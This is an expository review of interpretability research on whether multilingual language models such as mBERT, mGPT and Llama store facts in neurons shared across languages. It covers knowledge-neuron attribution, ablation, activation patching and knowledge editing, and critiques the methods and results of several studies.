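# Neurons that encode a concept together with the language it is expressed in

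## Concepts, languages and neurons in a multilingual model

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. mBERT, an early and much studied example, was released by Google in 2018 and trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. Asked for the capital of Ireland, such a model may well produce "Dublin" in English and "Dublín" in Spanish. Both answers are correct, but they don't show how the network produced them. It might use the same internal parts for both questions. It might store the fact twice, in parts that work only for English and in others that work only for Spanish. Or the parts involved might respond to the fact and the language together, so that neither description fits.

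The difference matters when a developer wants to correct a fact that has changed or that the model learned wrongly. One correction is enough only if the languages use the same parts of the model. Otherwise, a correction made in English leaves the Spanish answer unchanged. Models also commonly answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Explaining this cross-lingual inconsistency also involves asking whether the languages share the same parts.

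A *unit* is any component of the model whose activity researchers can measure or change. In most experiments it is a neuron (defined below). In some it is a learned feature, a pattern of activity across many neurons that a second network is trained to find; *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that such features are better units of analysis than neurons. In a few recent experiments it is an expert block, a sub-network that the model uses for some words and skips for others. A *shared* unit responds to, or matters for, the same concept or fact in several languages, and a *language-bound* unit does so in only one. A *mixed* unit's response depends on both the concept and the language.

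### What a neuron is

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. In BERT-base, the English model used in much of the early work, the list has 768 entries. The state passes through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base), each containing two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block works on each token's state separately. Each block adds its result to the state, so the state is a running total of contributions from every layer. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

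Apart from some constant terms, the feed-forward block computes

FFN(h) = f(h W₁) W₂

where h is the incoming state, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers fixed in training, and f is a simple function that lets large positive numbers through and flattens negative ones to roughly zero. The product h W₁ is longer than h itself: 3,072 numbers in BERT-base. A neuron is one coordinate of this longer list after f has acted on it, and its value for a given token is its activation. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, has about 2.29 million.

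Neuron i has an activation aᵢ = f(h · kᵢ), where h is the incoming state and kᵢ is the neuron's column of W₁. The block's output is the sum of aᵢvᵢ over all neurons, where vᵢ is the neuron's row of W₂. Researchers often describe this as a memory in which kᵢ is a key that matches certain inputs and vᵢ is the value that a match adds to the state. The value vᵢ is the same whatever the language of the text, and only its weight aᵢ varies. A neuron that is active for the Irish capital in both English and Spanish therefore pushes the state in the same direction both times, so something else in the network must determine whether the word comes out as "Dublin" or "Dublín".

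Many newer models, including Llama, use a gated version of the block, which multiplies f(h W₁) entry by entry by a second product, h W₃, before applying W₂. A neuron's "activation" could then mean either the output of f or the full product. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) use the output of f and count a neuron as activated when that output exceeds zero. Using the full product instead could give a different list of active neurons for the same model and text.

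### Facts as triples, and the mLAMA dataset

To compare languages, an experimenter needs the same fact in each of them. The usual format is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A template turns the triple into a fill-in-the-blank query, "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right object first. This definition of knowledge is narrow, but it lets experimenters test the model without training it further or judging free text.

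The standard parallel collection is mLAMA, which covers 53 languages. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) made it in *Multilingual LAMA* by translating an English set called LAMA. They translated the templates with Google Translate and took the names of people and places from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. English has 37,498 triples, but on average only 43% of the triples exist in a given language, so raw scores for two languages are based on different sets of facts. Some of the translations are rough, but this seems to have little effect on accuracy. On 14 languages that also had hand-translated templates, accuracy was 0.24 with the machine translations and 0.23 with the human ones.

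Kassner and colleagues also had the model rank only objects of the right kind, such as cities, instead of letting it choose any word. With a free choice, it can fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. For example, mBERT tends to complete "X was born in ___" with a year. If the model splits a name into several tokens, as it does the French "Hambourg", they gave the name several blanks and scored it by the average log probability of its tokens.

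With this set-up, mBERT performed reasonably well in 21 languages. In the other 32, it reached less than 60% of its English accuracy on the same facts. The language of the question also biased its errors. For queries of the form "X was created in ___", the most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German and Italy in Italian, although the queries in all three languages were based on the same triples. Choosing the answer that most languages agreed on raised accuracy to 41.1%, compared with 35.0% for mBERT in English alone and 38.5% for the English-only BERT.

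Kassner and colleagues concluded that mBERT has no common representation of an entity such as Paris across languages. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. A model could store a fact in shared neurons and still fail in Japanese because it processes the template incorrectly or cannot assemble the name from its pieces. It could also store a separate copy of the fact for each of the 53 languages and answer correctly in all of them. Accuracy scores do not distinguish these cases, so later work measures what happens inside the network.

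### Four patterns of response

Suppose someone records a neuron's average activation on texts about earthquakes and texts about joy, each in Spanish and in English. Four simple patterns are possible, here with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Earthquake, Spanish | Earthquake, English | Joy, Spanish | Joy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept neuron | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Language neuron | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
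| Additive mixed neuron | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combination-only neuron | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept neuron is a shared unit for "earthquake". The language neuron responds to Spanish, whatever the topic. In the additive neuron, earthquake contributes 2 and Spanish contributes 2, and the activation is their sum. The combination-only neuron needs both at once; it is language-bound as far as earthquakes go, and it is a mixed unit too, since neither the topic alone nor the language alone moves it. (Statistics can divide any neuron's response into a part due to the concept, a part due to the language and a part due to their combination.)

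All four neurons have the same number in the first column, so a study of earthquakes in Spanish could not tell them apart. Adding English texts about earthquakes helps only partly, because the language neuron and the combination-only neuron both show 4 and 0. A researcher who tested a single concept might therefore mistake a Spanish neuron for a Spanish earthquake neuron. The design needs at least two concepts and two languages, but many published experiments test only one concept or only one language.

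The patterns also predict different effects of ablation, which means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Ablating the concept neuron should make the model worse on text about earthquakes in both languages, but not on text about joy. Ablating the language neuron should hurt Spanish on every topic and leave English unaffected. Ablating the additive neuron should cause the largest loss on earthquakes in Spanish, about half as much on earthquakes in English and on joy in Spanish, and none on joy in English. Ablating the combination-only neuron should affect only earthquakes in Spanish.

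These predictions assume that the damage is proportional to the lost activation and that no other neuron takes over, but both assumptions can fail in real networks. For example, Tang and colleagues identified language neurons in Llama 2 by selecting those whose activity was most concentrated on one or two languages, about 23,000 in the 70-billion-parameter model. When they set the neurons for Chinese to zero, the quality of the model's Chinese answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 4.18, so the selected neurons do matter for Chinese. But French also fell, from 4.19 to 3.56, while Vietnamese hardly changed, so the table's 4, 0, 4, 0 pattern is an idealisation.

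A neuron that encodes Spanish can be mistaken for one that encodes a fact. Switching it off will lower the probability of "Dublín" after a Spanish question about Ireland, but it will also lower the probability of any other Spanish answer. A drop on one fact is weak evidence that a neuron encodes that fact until someone has checked unrelated facts in the same language.

### Knowledge neurons and their scores

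Much of the research on multilingual facts builds on a method developed for English. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons in BERT-base that contribute most to a correct answer. They gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of how much its activation adds to the probability of that answer, and called the highest scorers *knowledge neurons*. Despite the name, a high score does not establish that a neuron stores a fact, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that these neurons do.

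The score uses integrated gradients, a technique from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Let w be the neuron's actual activation for a query, and let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when someone forces the neuron to the value x. The score is

Attr = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P, that is, how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. As α runs from 0 to 1, the neuron moves from zero up to its actual value. The integral averages the slope along the way, and the factor w turns the average slope into a total change. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral by adding up 20 steps. The slope at the actual value alone would be a poor guide, because it can be close to zero for a neuron that has already done all it can for the answer.

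If a neuron's actual activation is 5, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.10 with the neuron at zero and 0.45 with it at 5, the average slope between the two points is 0.07 per unit, however the curve bends in between. Integrated gradients multiplies this average slope by the activation, which gives 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, the difference between the two probabilities. So when only one neuron varies, its integrated-gradients score equals its ablation score, apart from the error of using 20 steps, and ablation is the more direct way to compute it.

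The formula that Dai and colleagues give varies one neuron and holds the others fixed, but their program almost certainly scales all the neurons in a layer together, from zero to their actual values. Treating each of the 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and 9 prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, which would mean about half a million calculations a second, far more than their graphics cards could plausibly manage. When a layer's neurons are scaled together, one gradient calculation gives the slopes for the entire layer, and the total drops to 2,160.

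The change affects what a score means because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of everything that varies add up to the total change in the output. When a whole layer varies, the 3,072 scores add up to the difference between the probability with the layer at zero and the probability with the layer intact, so each neuron's score is a share of that difference. Suppose only two neurons in the layer matter, and the probability is 0.10 with both off and 0.45 with both on. If either neuron alone is enough to keep the probability at 0.45, switching one off changes nothing, and each scores 0 when varied alone. If both are needed, switching either one off lowers the probability by 0.35, and each scores 0.35 when varied alone. When the two are scaled together, each scores 0.175 in both cases, provided their roles are symmetrical. A layer-wide score therefore cannot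 distinguish a neuron with a backup from one the model needs, and a high score is a reason to run the ablation, which may give a different result.

The score also depends on the starting value, or baseline. Zero is the conventional choice, but a neuron's ordinary value may be some way from zero. If the neuron in the example typically has a value of 3 on unrelated text, and the probability of "Dublin" at 3 is 0.30, then its score is 0.15 when measured from 3, compared with 0.35 when measured from zero. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns that the choice of baseline can change scores dramatically. Two studies that both report "integrated gradients" may therefore pick out different neurons if their baselines differ.

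Dai and colleagues took two more steps to get from scores to knowledge neurons. For each wording of a query, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that did not recur across most wordings of the same fact, reasoning that these were tied to a particular phrase rather than to the fact. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. They adjusted the second threshold until the average fell between two and five, so this count is not evidence that a fact occupies four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

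Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.45 would fall to about 0.32, which is often still high enough for the correct answer to remain the most probable. The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* reproduces the general pattern, with somewhat larger side effects on unrelated facts than Dai and colleagues found. All of these results concern one small English model, and Dai and colleagues named multilingual models as an interesting next step.

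### Active, predictive, or used

The experiments on multilingual models offer three kinds of evidence about a unit, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest evidence is that a unit is active when the model handles a fact. For comparison, Dai and colleagues picked neurons by high activation instead of attribution. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5%. Their average activation was 2.47 on sentences that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random sentences, so they were active nearly all the time. Finding such neurons in both English and Spanish is therefore almost no evidence about whether the two languages have a fact in common.

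A stronger finding is that a unit *predicts* the concept, meaning that it is active on earthquake texts and inactive on others, or that a simple classifier can predict the topic from its activation alone. This rules out neurons that are always on. It doesn't show that the model uses the unit, since information can be present in a network without influencing the output.

Testing whether a unit affects the model's answer requires changing the unit and observing the answer. Researchers can ablate the unit, double its activation, or use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, they could run a Spanish question about the capital of Ireland, save the hidden state at the country's name, and paste it into an English run about the capital of France. If the English answer switches from "Paris" to "Dublin", the pasted state carried the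 identity of the country in a form that the model can use in English. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes interventions of this kind, which identify the hidden states with the strongest causal effect on a fact's prediction.

Even interventions need a comparison group, because almost any neuron has some effect on almost any answer. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven models and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For 92% of the neurons in BERT-base, a small shift changed this probability in near-perfect proportion, about half of them upwards and half downwards. Integrated gradients predicted these measured effects with a correlation of 0.74 in BERT-base but only 0.29 to 0.59 in four larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. Part of the gap may arise because an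 attribution score multiplies the slope by the activation, while the measured effect is the slope alone. Still, a list of high-scoring neurons from a large model deserves less trust than one from BERT-base until someone has intervened on those neurons. An ablation that changes nothing also does not prove a neuron irrelevant, as the pair with a backup showed.

### Two opposite uses of "language-independent"

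The term "language-independent" causes confusion in this literature. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) find the knowledge neurons for a fact in each language separately and call those that appear in every list "language-independent knowledge neurons". In their example, one edit to these neurons should change the capital of Tanzania from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma in all the languages, because the languages share them. Kassner and colleagues use the term in a similar sense when they conclude that mBERT does not store knowledge in a language-independent way.

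Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, use "language-independent" in the opposite sense to Chen and colleagues. They call a fact "language-independent" when the model represents it with separate neurons for each language, and "cross-lingual" when languages share the neurons. Both papers use mBERT and mLAMA and report finding language-independent representations, but this is evidence for shared neurons in Chen and colleagues' paper and against them in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

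## Neurons that matter for the same fact in several languages

In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons shared by English and Chinese. Besides mBERT, they used mGPT, which covers 61 languages and predicts the next word instead of filling in a blank. For each fact in mLAMA, they scored every neuron on an English query and its Chinese version, and kept the neurons that scored highly on both. A year later, most of the same researchers repeated the search in seven languages. The new neurons had a larger effect on the chosen facts, but switching them off also changed most of the model's other answers.

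### English and Chinese

Chen and colleagues first replaced the zero baseline in the attribution score, on the grounds that zero is a poor stand-in for "no information". Their baseline is the activation a neuron has when one word of the query is missing. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", they put a neutral token in place of "Ireland" (a mask in mBERT, an end-of-text marker in mGPT) and recorded the neuron's activation w′. The score for that word is

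Attr = (w − w′) × ∫₀¹ P′(w′ + α(w − w′)) dα

where w is the activation on the full query and P′ is again the slope of the correct answer's probability. They did this for each word in turn, added up the results, and divided by the total for all neurons in the same layer.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the full query, 2 without "Ireland", 4 without "capital", and 5 when any other word is missing. If the probability of "Dublin" rises by 0.07 per unit of activation throughout, "Ireland" contributes 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, "capital" contributes 0.07, and the sum is 0.28. A neuron that stays at 5 whichever word is missing scores zero, whereas a zero baseline would have given it 0.35, so the new baseline filters out neurons that are always active. The final division is harder to defend because it turns each score into a share of the layer's total, and a neuron can get a large share of a layer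 that hardly affects the answer.

Attribution scores also tend to be larger in one language than in another, so a single cut-off would select many neurons in one and almost none in the other. Chen and colleagues therefore set each language's cut-off at a fraction of the highest score in that language, and allowed the fraction to differ between languages. The shared neurons for a fact are those selected in both languages.

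Two unrelated lists of neurons will overlap somewhat by chance. If each contained 1% of mBERT's 36,864 neurons, or about 369, we would expect three or four neurons to be on both. If both lists came entirely from the last two layers, we would expect about 22. An intersection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the lists for *different* facts overlap.

Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, compared Chinese and English knowledge neurons for relations in mBERT. The overlap was 17.9% when the relation was the same in both languages and 11.5% when it was different. They take the gap as evidence that language-independent knowledge neurons exist, which seems fair, but the overlap for different relations was still nearly two thirds as large. They also shifted Chinese hidden states towards English in the middle layers by subtracting the average Chinese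 state and adding the average English one. The overlap rose to 18.5% for the same relation and 11.9% for different ones, so about two thirds of the increase was not specific to the relation.

In both of Chen and colleagues' models, the shared neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. mGPT's knowledge neurons for a single language were more spread out, with some in the early and middle layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model encodes a language-independent fact only near the end. But very little processing remains after the last layer, and a neuron adds the same vector to the state in every language. To help in both languages, a neuron there has to make both the English and the Chinese answer more likely, or make competing answers less likely. A neuron that favours city names in general would do that without encoding anything about Ireland.

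### What the editing scores mean

To test the shared neurons, Chen and colleagues suppressed or enhanced them and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They divided this change by the change for an unrelated fact, chosen at random from a different relation. Their score is the sum of the ratios for suppression and enhancement. If the edits affect both facts equally, each ratio is 1, so edits with no specificity score 2.

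| Queries and model | Shared neurons | Neurons found in the other language | Both languages edited in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mBERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English, mGPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |
| Chinese, mBERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese, mGPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |

Editing a fact through neurons found in the other language scored between 2.139 and 2.400, barely better than no specificity. Knowledge neurons found in English are therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter for the same fact in Chinese, and vice versa. The shared neurons did better in every row, but only slightly in English. A score of 2.359 means that the chosen fact moved about 1.2 times as far as an unrelated one. In Chinese, the factor was between 3.6 and 4.4.

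Chen and colleagues stress the Chinese results, where editing the two languages one after the other scored about half as well as editing the shared neurons. They suggest that several edits may confuse the model. In English, however, editing one language after the other scored higher than editing the shared neurons, with 3.800 against 2.359 in mBERT and 4.285 against 2.542 in mGPT. It is odd that the same neurons should be so much more specific in Chinese than in English. The denominator may be part of the reason. If unrelated Chinese facts start with very low probabilities, they can't fall much further, and a small denominator makes the ratio large.

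These edits also did less than the single change in the Tanzanian example, which moves the capital to Dodoma in every language. They made the correct answer more or less probable but never replaced it with a different one.

### Neurons with a backup

Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons in which either one is enough for the model to recall a fact. Switching off one neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer by no more than a small threshold, while switching off both lowers it by more than a large threshold. They call these *degenerate knowledge neurons*, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. They avoid the word "redundant" because each neuron may also matter for other facts, which the model would recall less well without it.

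A backup could involve any number of neurons, but the number of groups doubles with each neuron added. Ten knowledge neurons form 1,023 groups but only 45 pairs, so Chen and colleagues limited their search to pairs. They first switched off each neuron alone, kept the ones whose loss made little difference, and then tested them in pairs.

Chen and colleagues also found backups in the single-language models BERT and GPT-2, so storing a fact once per language can't be the only reason they exist. Backups complicate the search for shared neurons. If a neuron helps with a fact in both English and Chinese but has a backup that works only in English, switching off the neuron would damage only the Chinese answer, making it look specific to Chinese.

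As an application, they used the average activation of degenerate neurons to decide whether a statement was true. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted statements that are true) with recall (the share of true statements that are accepted). In Chinese, mGPT's score rose from 0.0004 to 0.669, an improvement of 167,150%. The percentage is so large because the starting score was close to zero. If there was one false statement for every true one, as their description suggests, a checker that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667. Their six results range from 0.415 to 0.669, and only one beats this baseline, by 0.002, so the experiment adds little to the case for these neurons.

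### From two languages to seven

In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that the earlier work used one wording per fact, although models often answer differently when a question is rephrased, and covered only two languages. To address both weaknesses, they built RML-LAMA, a dataset of 7,849 facts from eight relations in English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. It has about 172,000 queries, or roughly three wordings of each fact in each language. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote the rephrased queries from LAMA's English rewordings and mLAMA's translations. The researchers ran the search on mBERT, mGPT, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

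Intersecting the sets from seven languages can discard neurons that matter in all of them, because a neuron has to pass the cut-off in every language. Suppose that, because of noise, such a neuron passes in each language only 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would stay in the intersection 64% of the time with two languages, but only 21% of the time with seven. A single language that the model knows badly can leave the intersection empty. On the other hand, neurons that pass by luck drop out even faster. Cao and colleagues found that suppressing or enhancing the intersected neurons had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

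Their own method, MATRICE, uses averages instead. For each neuron and language, it starts from the attribution scores for the different wordings and computes

s = α₁ × mean − α₂ × standard deviation

where α₁ and α₂ are weights that they choose. The subtraction penalises neurons that depend on a particular phrasing. Take two neurons with an average score of 0.6 over three wordings, one with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the other with 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6. With both weights at 1, the first gets 0.52 and the second −0.11. MATRICE then puts the seven languages on a common scale, applies the same kind of formula across them, and keeps every neuron above a fraction of the highest result. A neuron can now survive a poor score in one language if it does well in the others.

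The published formula goes wrong when it puts the scores on a common scale. As printed, it takes one neuron's scores in the different languages, subtracts the lowest, and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Suppose one neuron scores 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006 in three languages, and another scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The second matters a hundred times as much, but the formula turns both sets of scores into 0, 0.5 and 1. A neuron that scores 0.5 in all three languages, which is what one would hope to find, gives zero divided by zero. With seven languages and equal weights, a neuron gets the best possible result if it scores equally in six languages and lower in the seventh, however small its scores are.

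This is probably a misprint. Cao and colleagues introduce the step because scores are larger in some languages than in others, and in their summary of the algorithm they describe normalising "for each language". Taking the minimum and maximum over all the neurons in one language would correct for this and keep the hundredfold difference. The MATRICE code would show how the scores were normalised, but it does not appear to be public. The repository *AMIG*, by heng840, implements the 2023 method, which has no such step.

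Cao and colleagues also tested the method with each half removed. With a single wording, the neurons' effect on the correct answer was 82.5% to 86.5% of the full method's, depending on the model. With several wordings but the seven languages again intersected, it was 90.5% to 93.5%. The shrinking intersections therefore seem to have done less harm than their argument implies, and less than the earlier method's reliance on one wording.

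The selected neurons again lie disproportionately in the last few layers of all four models, although mGPT and the two Llamas also have some in early and middle layers. An equal number of randomly chosen neurons usually had less effect on the correct answer, but in rare cases had more.

### Erasing one fact and changing most others

In the erasure test, Cao and colleagues set the feed-forward weights of the selected neurons to zero and queried the model in all seven languages. They report reliability (whether the edit worked on the query itself), generality (whether it worked on rewordings) and locality (how many unrelated predictions stayed the same). The averages for Llama 3, in percent, are:

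| Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATRICE | 68.23 | 61.52 | 10.12 |
| Intersection | 50.29 | 44.53 | 9.16 |
| Random | 40.85 | 35.81 | 7.10 |

MATRICE is clearly ahead on reliability and generality, and it also leads in the other three models. But the procedure is imprecise. After an edit meant to remove one fact, about nine in ten unrelated predictions changed. Erasing random neurons also counted as a success in 41% of cases, presumably because it damaged the model so badly that it got the chosen fact wrong along with everything else. MATRICE's success rate was 27 points higher.

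Comparing the columns also suggests that erasure was not specific. It appears to have removed 68% of the chosen facts while changing 90% of the unrelated predictions, and a specific edit should affect the chosen facts more. The formula for reliability counts the cases in which the edited model gives the intended answer. Erasure has no intended answer, so the 68% presumably counts the cases in which the model no longer gives the correct one. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since an unrelated prediction counts as changed even if one wrong answer replaces another. The damage might also have built up if the model was not restored between edits, but neither possibility would mean that the neurons are specific to a fact.

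Cao and colleagues attribute the low locality to the number of neurons edited. To change an answer in seven languages and several wordings, they had to lower the threshold and edit a relatively large set, and the extra neurons introduced noise and damaged other facts. They call this a general bottleneck in knowledge editing. The random results fit their explanation, since an equally large set of arbitrary neurons did about the same damage to unrelated predictions. But this result also means that "the neurons for this fact" can't be read as neurons that serve only this fact. The test shows at most that the fact depends on these neurons more than on random ones.

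A better comparison would have been to erase the neurons that MATRICE selects for another fact, ideally one with the same relation. If erasing the neurons selected for Finland's capital stopped the model from naming Ireland's capital just as often, the selected neurons would be for capitals in general, or for answering any question. Erasing random neurons can't rule this out, because most of them contribute little to any answer.

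The intersection baseline's results need some caution for a different reason. In a second test, Cao and colleagues replaced facts instead of erasing them, by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neuron's weights and adding the new answer's. In three of the four models, the intersection method's average reliability is the same to two decimal places in both tests (50.29 in Llama 3, 47.40 in Llama 2 and 35.86 in mBERT), which is unlikely to be chance because the seven scores behind each average differ. On the replacement test in Llama 3, MATRICE reached a reliability of 71.72 with a locality of 11.87, so changing the type of edit did little to reduce the side effects.

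Cao and colleagues ran two more experiments to show that the neurons are useful. In one, they collected questions that the models got wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, and doubled the activations of the shared neurons. For one relation in Finnish, Llama 3 then answered 45% of these questions correctly, compared with 28% for the intersection method. However, the attribution score is computed from the correct answer, so the method picks out neurons that raise the probability of that answer. Turning them up should produce some improvement whether or not the model could have found the answer by itself, so the result doesn't establish that the model already had the facts.

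They also taught the models new facts by training only the weights of the shared neurons. In English, Llama 3 learned 98% of the new facts and still answered 86% of the old ones correctly. When all the weights were trained, it learned 100% of the new facts but kept only 75% of the old ones. In Hungarian, training only the shared neurons taught the model 49% of the new facts, and it kept only 43% of the old ones, all of which it had answered correctly before. Restricting training to shared neurons may reduce forgetting, but it doesn't stop new facts from interfering with old ones.

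### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Chen, Cao and their colleagues treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters. They located 652 facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original state at a few neighbouring layers. The more this restores the answer's probability, the more information about the fact those layers carry. Hase and colleagues then inserted a false answer with ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward weight matrix, and repeated the edit at different layers.

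Tracing results barely predicted how well ROME edits worked, although ROME should work best at the layers tracing picks out if facts are best edited where the model stores them. At layer 6, where the edit is usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

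ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with three other editing methods, and with versions of the task in which they erased a true fact or strengthened it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding the same noise to the subject and training the model to recover the true answer.

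They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer may override what others have contributed. On this view, tracing shows where the information is during normal processing, while editing shows where someone can intervene, so a finding from one need not support a conclusion about the other.

This objection applies to the replacement test in *One Mind, Many Tongues*. Writing "England" into a set of neurons and getting "England" back in seven languages shows that the neurons can influence the answer in all seven, but not that they held the old fact. The objection applies less to ablation, which only removes what a neuron was contributing. Hase and colleagues also worked with whole layers, in English, and did not test neurons chosen by attribution score. Their result removes one argument for the shared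 neurons but doesn't show that the neurons are the wrong ones.

### Whether the neurons hold knowledge at all

Niu, Liu and colleagues make a more basic objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied Dai and colleagues' method to English grammar. Using BERT and 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they looked for neurons with high scores for the correct determiner. They found the same neuron for every noun that followed "these" or "those", and a second neuron for 93% of the nouns that followed "this" and 75% of the nouns that followed "that".

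Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including "several" and "both", which were not used in the search for it. It also affected "scattered", which has no grammatical number but usually comes before a plural noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. These grammatical patterns were as localised as facts by the measures Dai and colleagues had used, and the neurons were in the same top layers.

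Switching these neurons off flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on factual datasets, in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases. They accept that the neurons concentrate information, but argue that the rest of the model determines the final output.

They also ran two new tests on ROME, which reliably changes the answer it targets. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" instead of "Canada". After an edit that changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They say the feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", patterns in which words follow which, and think "knowledge" is the wrong name for these.

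A defender of knowledge neurons could reply that BERT chose the right determiner in nearly every sentence beforehand, so removing one or two neurons should rarely flip its choice if other neurons provide backup. The failures with Rome and tooth pain concern a different method, which rewrites weights. It also makes sense to ask whether English and Chinese share neurons, even if what those neurons hold shouldn't be called knowledge.

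The grammatical neurons are a more serious problem for the multilingual work. They show that the attribution method finds neurons for the kind of word that comes next as readily as neurons for a particular word. The answer to a question about a capital is a city name in every language, so a neuron that makes city names more likely would score highly for Dublin in both English and Chinese. It would remain in any intersection of the neurons found for each language, and it would sit in the last layers, where Chen and colleagues found most of their shared neurons. But it would not be specific to Dublin, because it would also score highly for other capitals, such as Helsinki.

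*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives direct evidence for neurons of this broader type. It selects 3,000 neurons per relation in a 7-billion-parameter model, using only English prompts, and reports that switching them off lowers accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested, including Chinese and Japanese. These neurons matter in several languages, but for a relation such as "capital of" rather than for the capital of any one country.

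### Later work with better controls

Hase and colleagues concluded that understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree, arguing that the work so far looked only at feed-forward blocks and would be more useful if it also included attention blocks and traced the whole path to an answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues did roughly this in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B and two-step questions. The model answers Washington when asked in English for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but Toronto when asked in Italian.

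Sun and colleagues traced the answer back to the neurons and attention heads (the parts of an attention block that work in parallel, each with its own weights) that contributed most to it. Many of the neurons were the same in several languages, including one that responds to the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic text. Switching off 50 of these neurons brought accuracy on the task close to zero, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The contrast is much clearer than in the MATRICE experiments, where random neurons did more than half as well as the selected ones.

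In the Italian example, the model's neurons for Canada were active instead of those for America. When Sun and colleagues turned the American group up tenfold and the Canadian group down, the answer changed from Toronto to Washington. They conclude that the model has the fact but that attention fails to retrieve it when the question is in Italian. Training only the 40 most important attention heads, on 2,000 Japanese examples, raised average accuracy over eight languages from 15.3% to 18.6%. This modest gain supports Niu and colleagues' hope that looking beyond the feed-forward blocks would help. Picking the wrong country doesn't fully explain the error in the Italian example, however, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not Toronto.

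The shared neurons in this study seem to stand for entities, such as the United States or Washington, more than for the fact that connects them. Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025), in *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, reach a related conclusion with Dai and colleagues' method in BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma. Some knowledge neurons encode an entity, while others have several roles and are hard to interpret. The overlap between languages was extensive, and some neurons recurred in all ten that they tested. Guerin and colleagues infer a "partially unified" system for retrieving facts, which is more cautious than the claim that a fact has its own language-independent neurons. (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, likewise find a shared set and use it for editing.)

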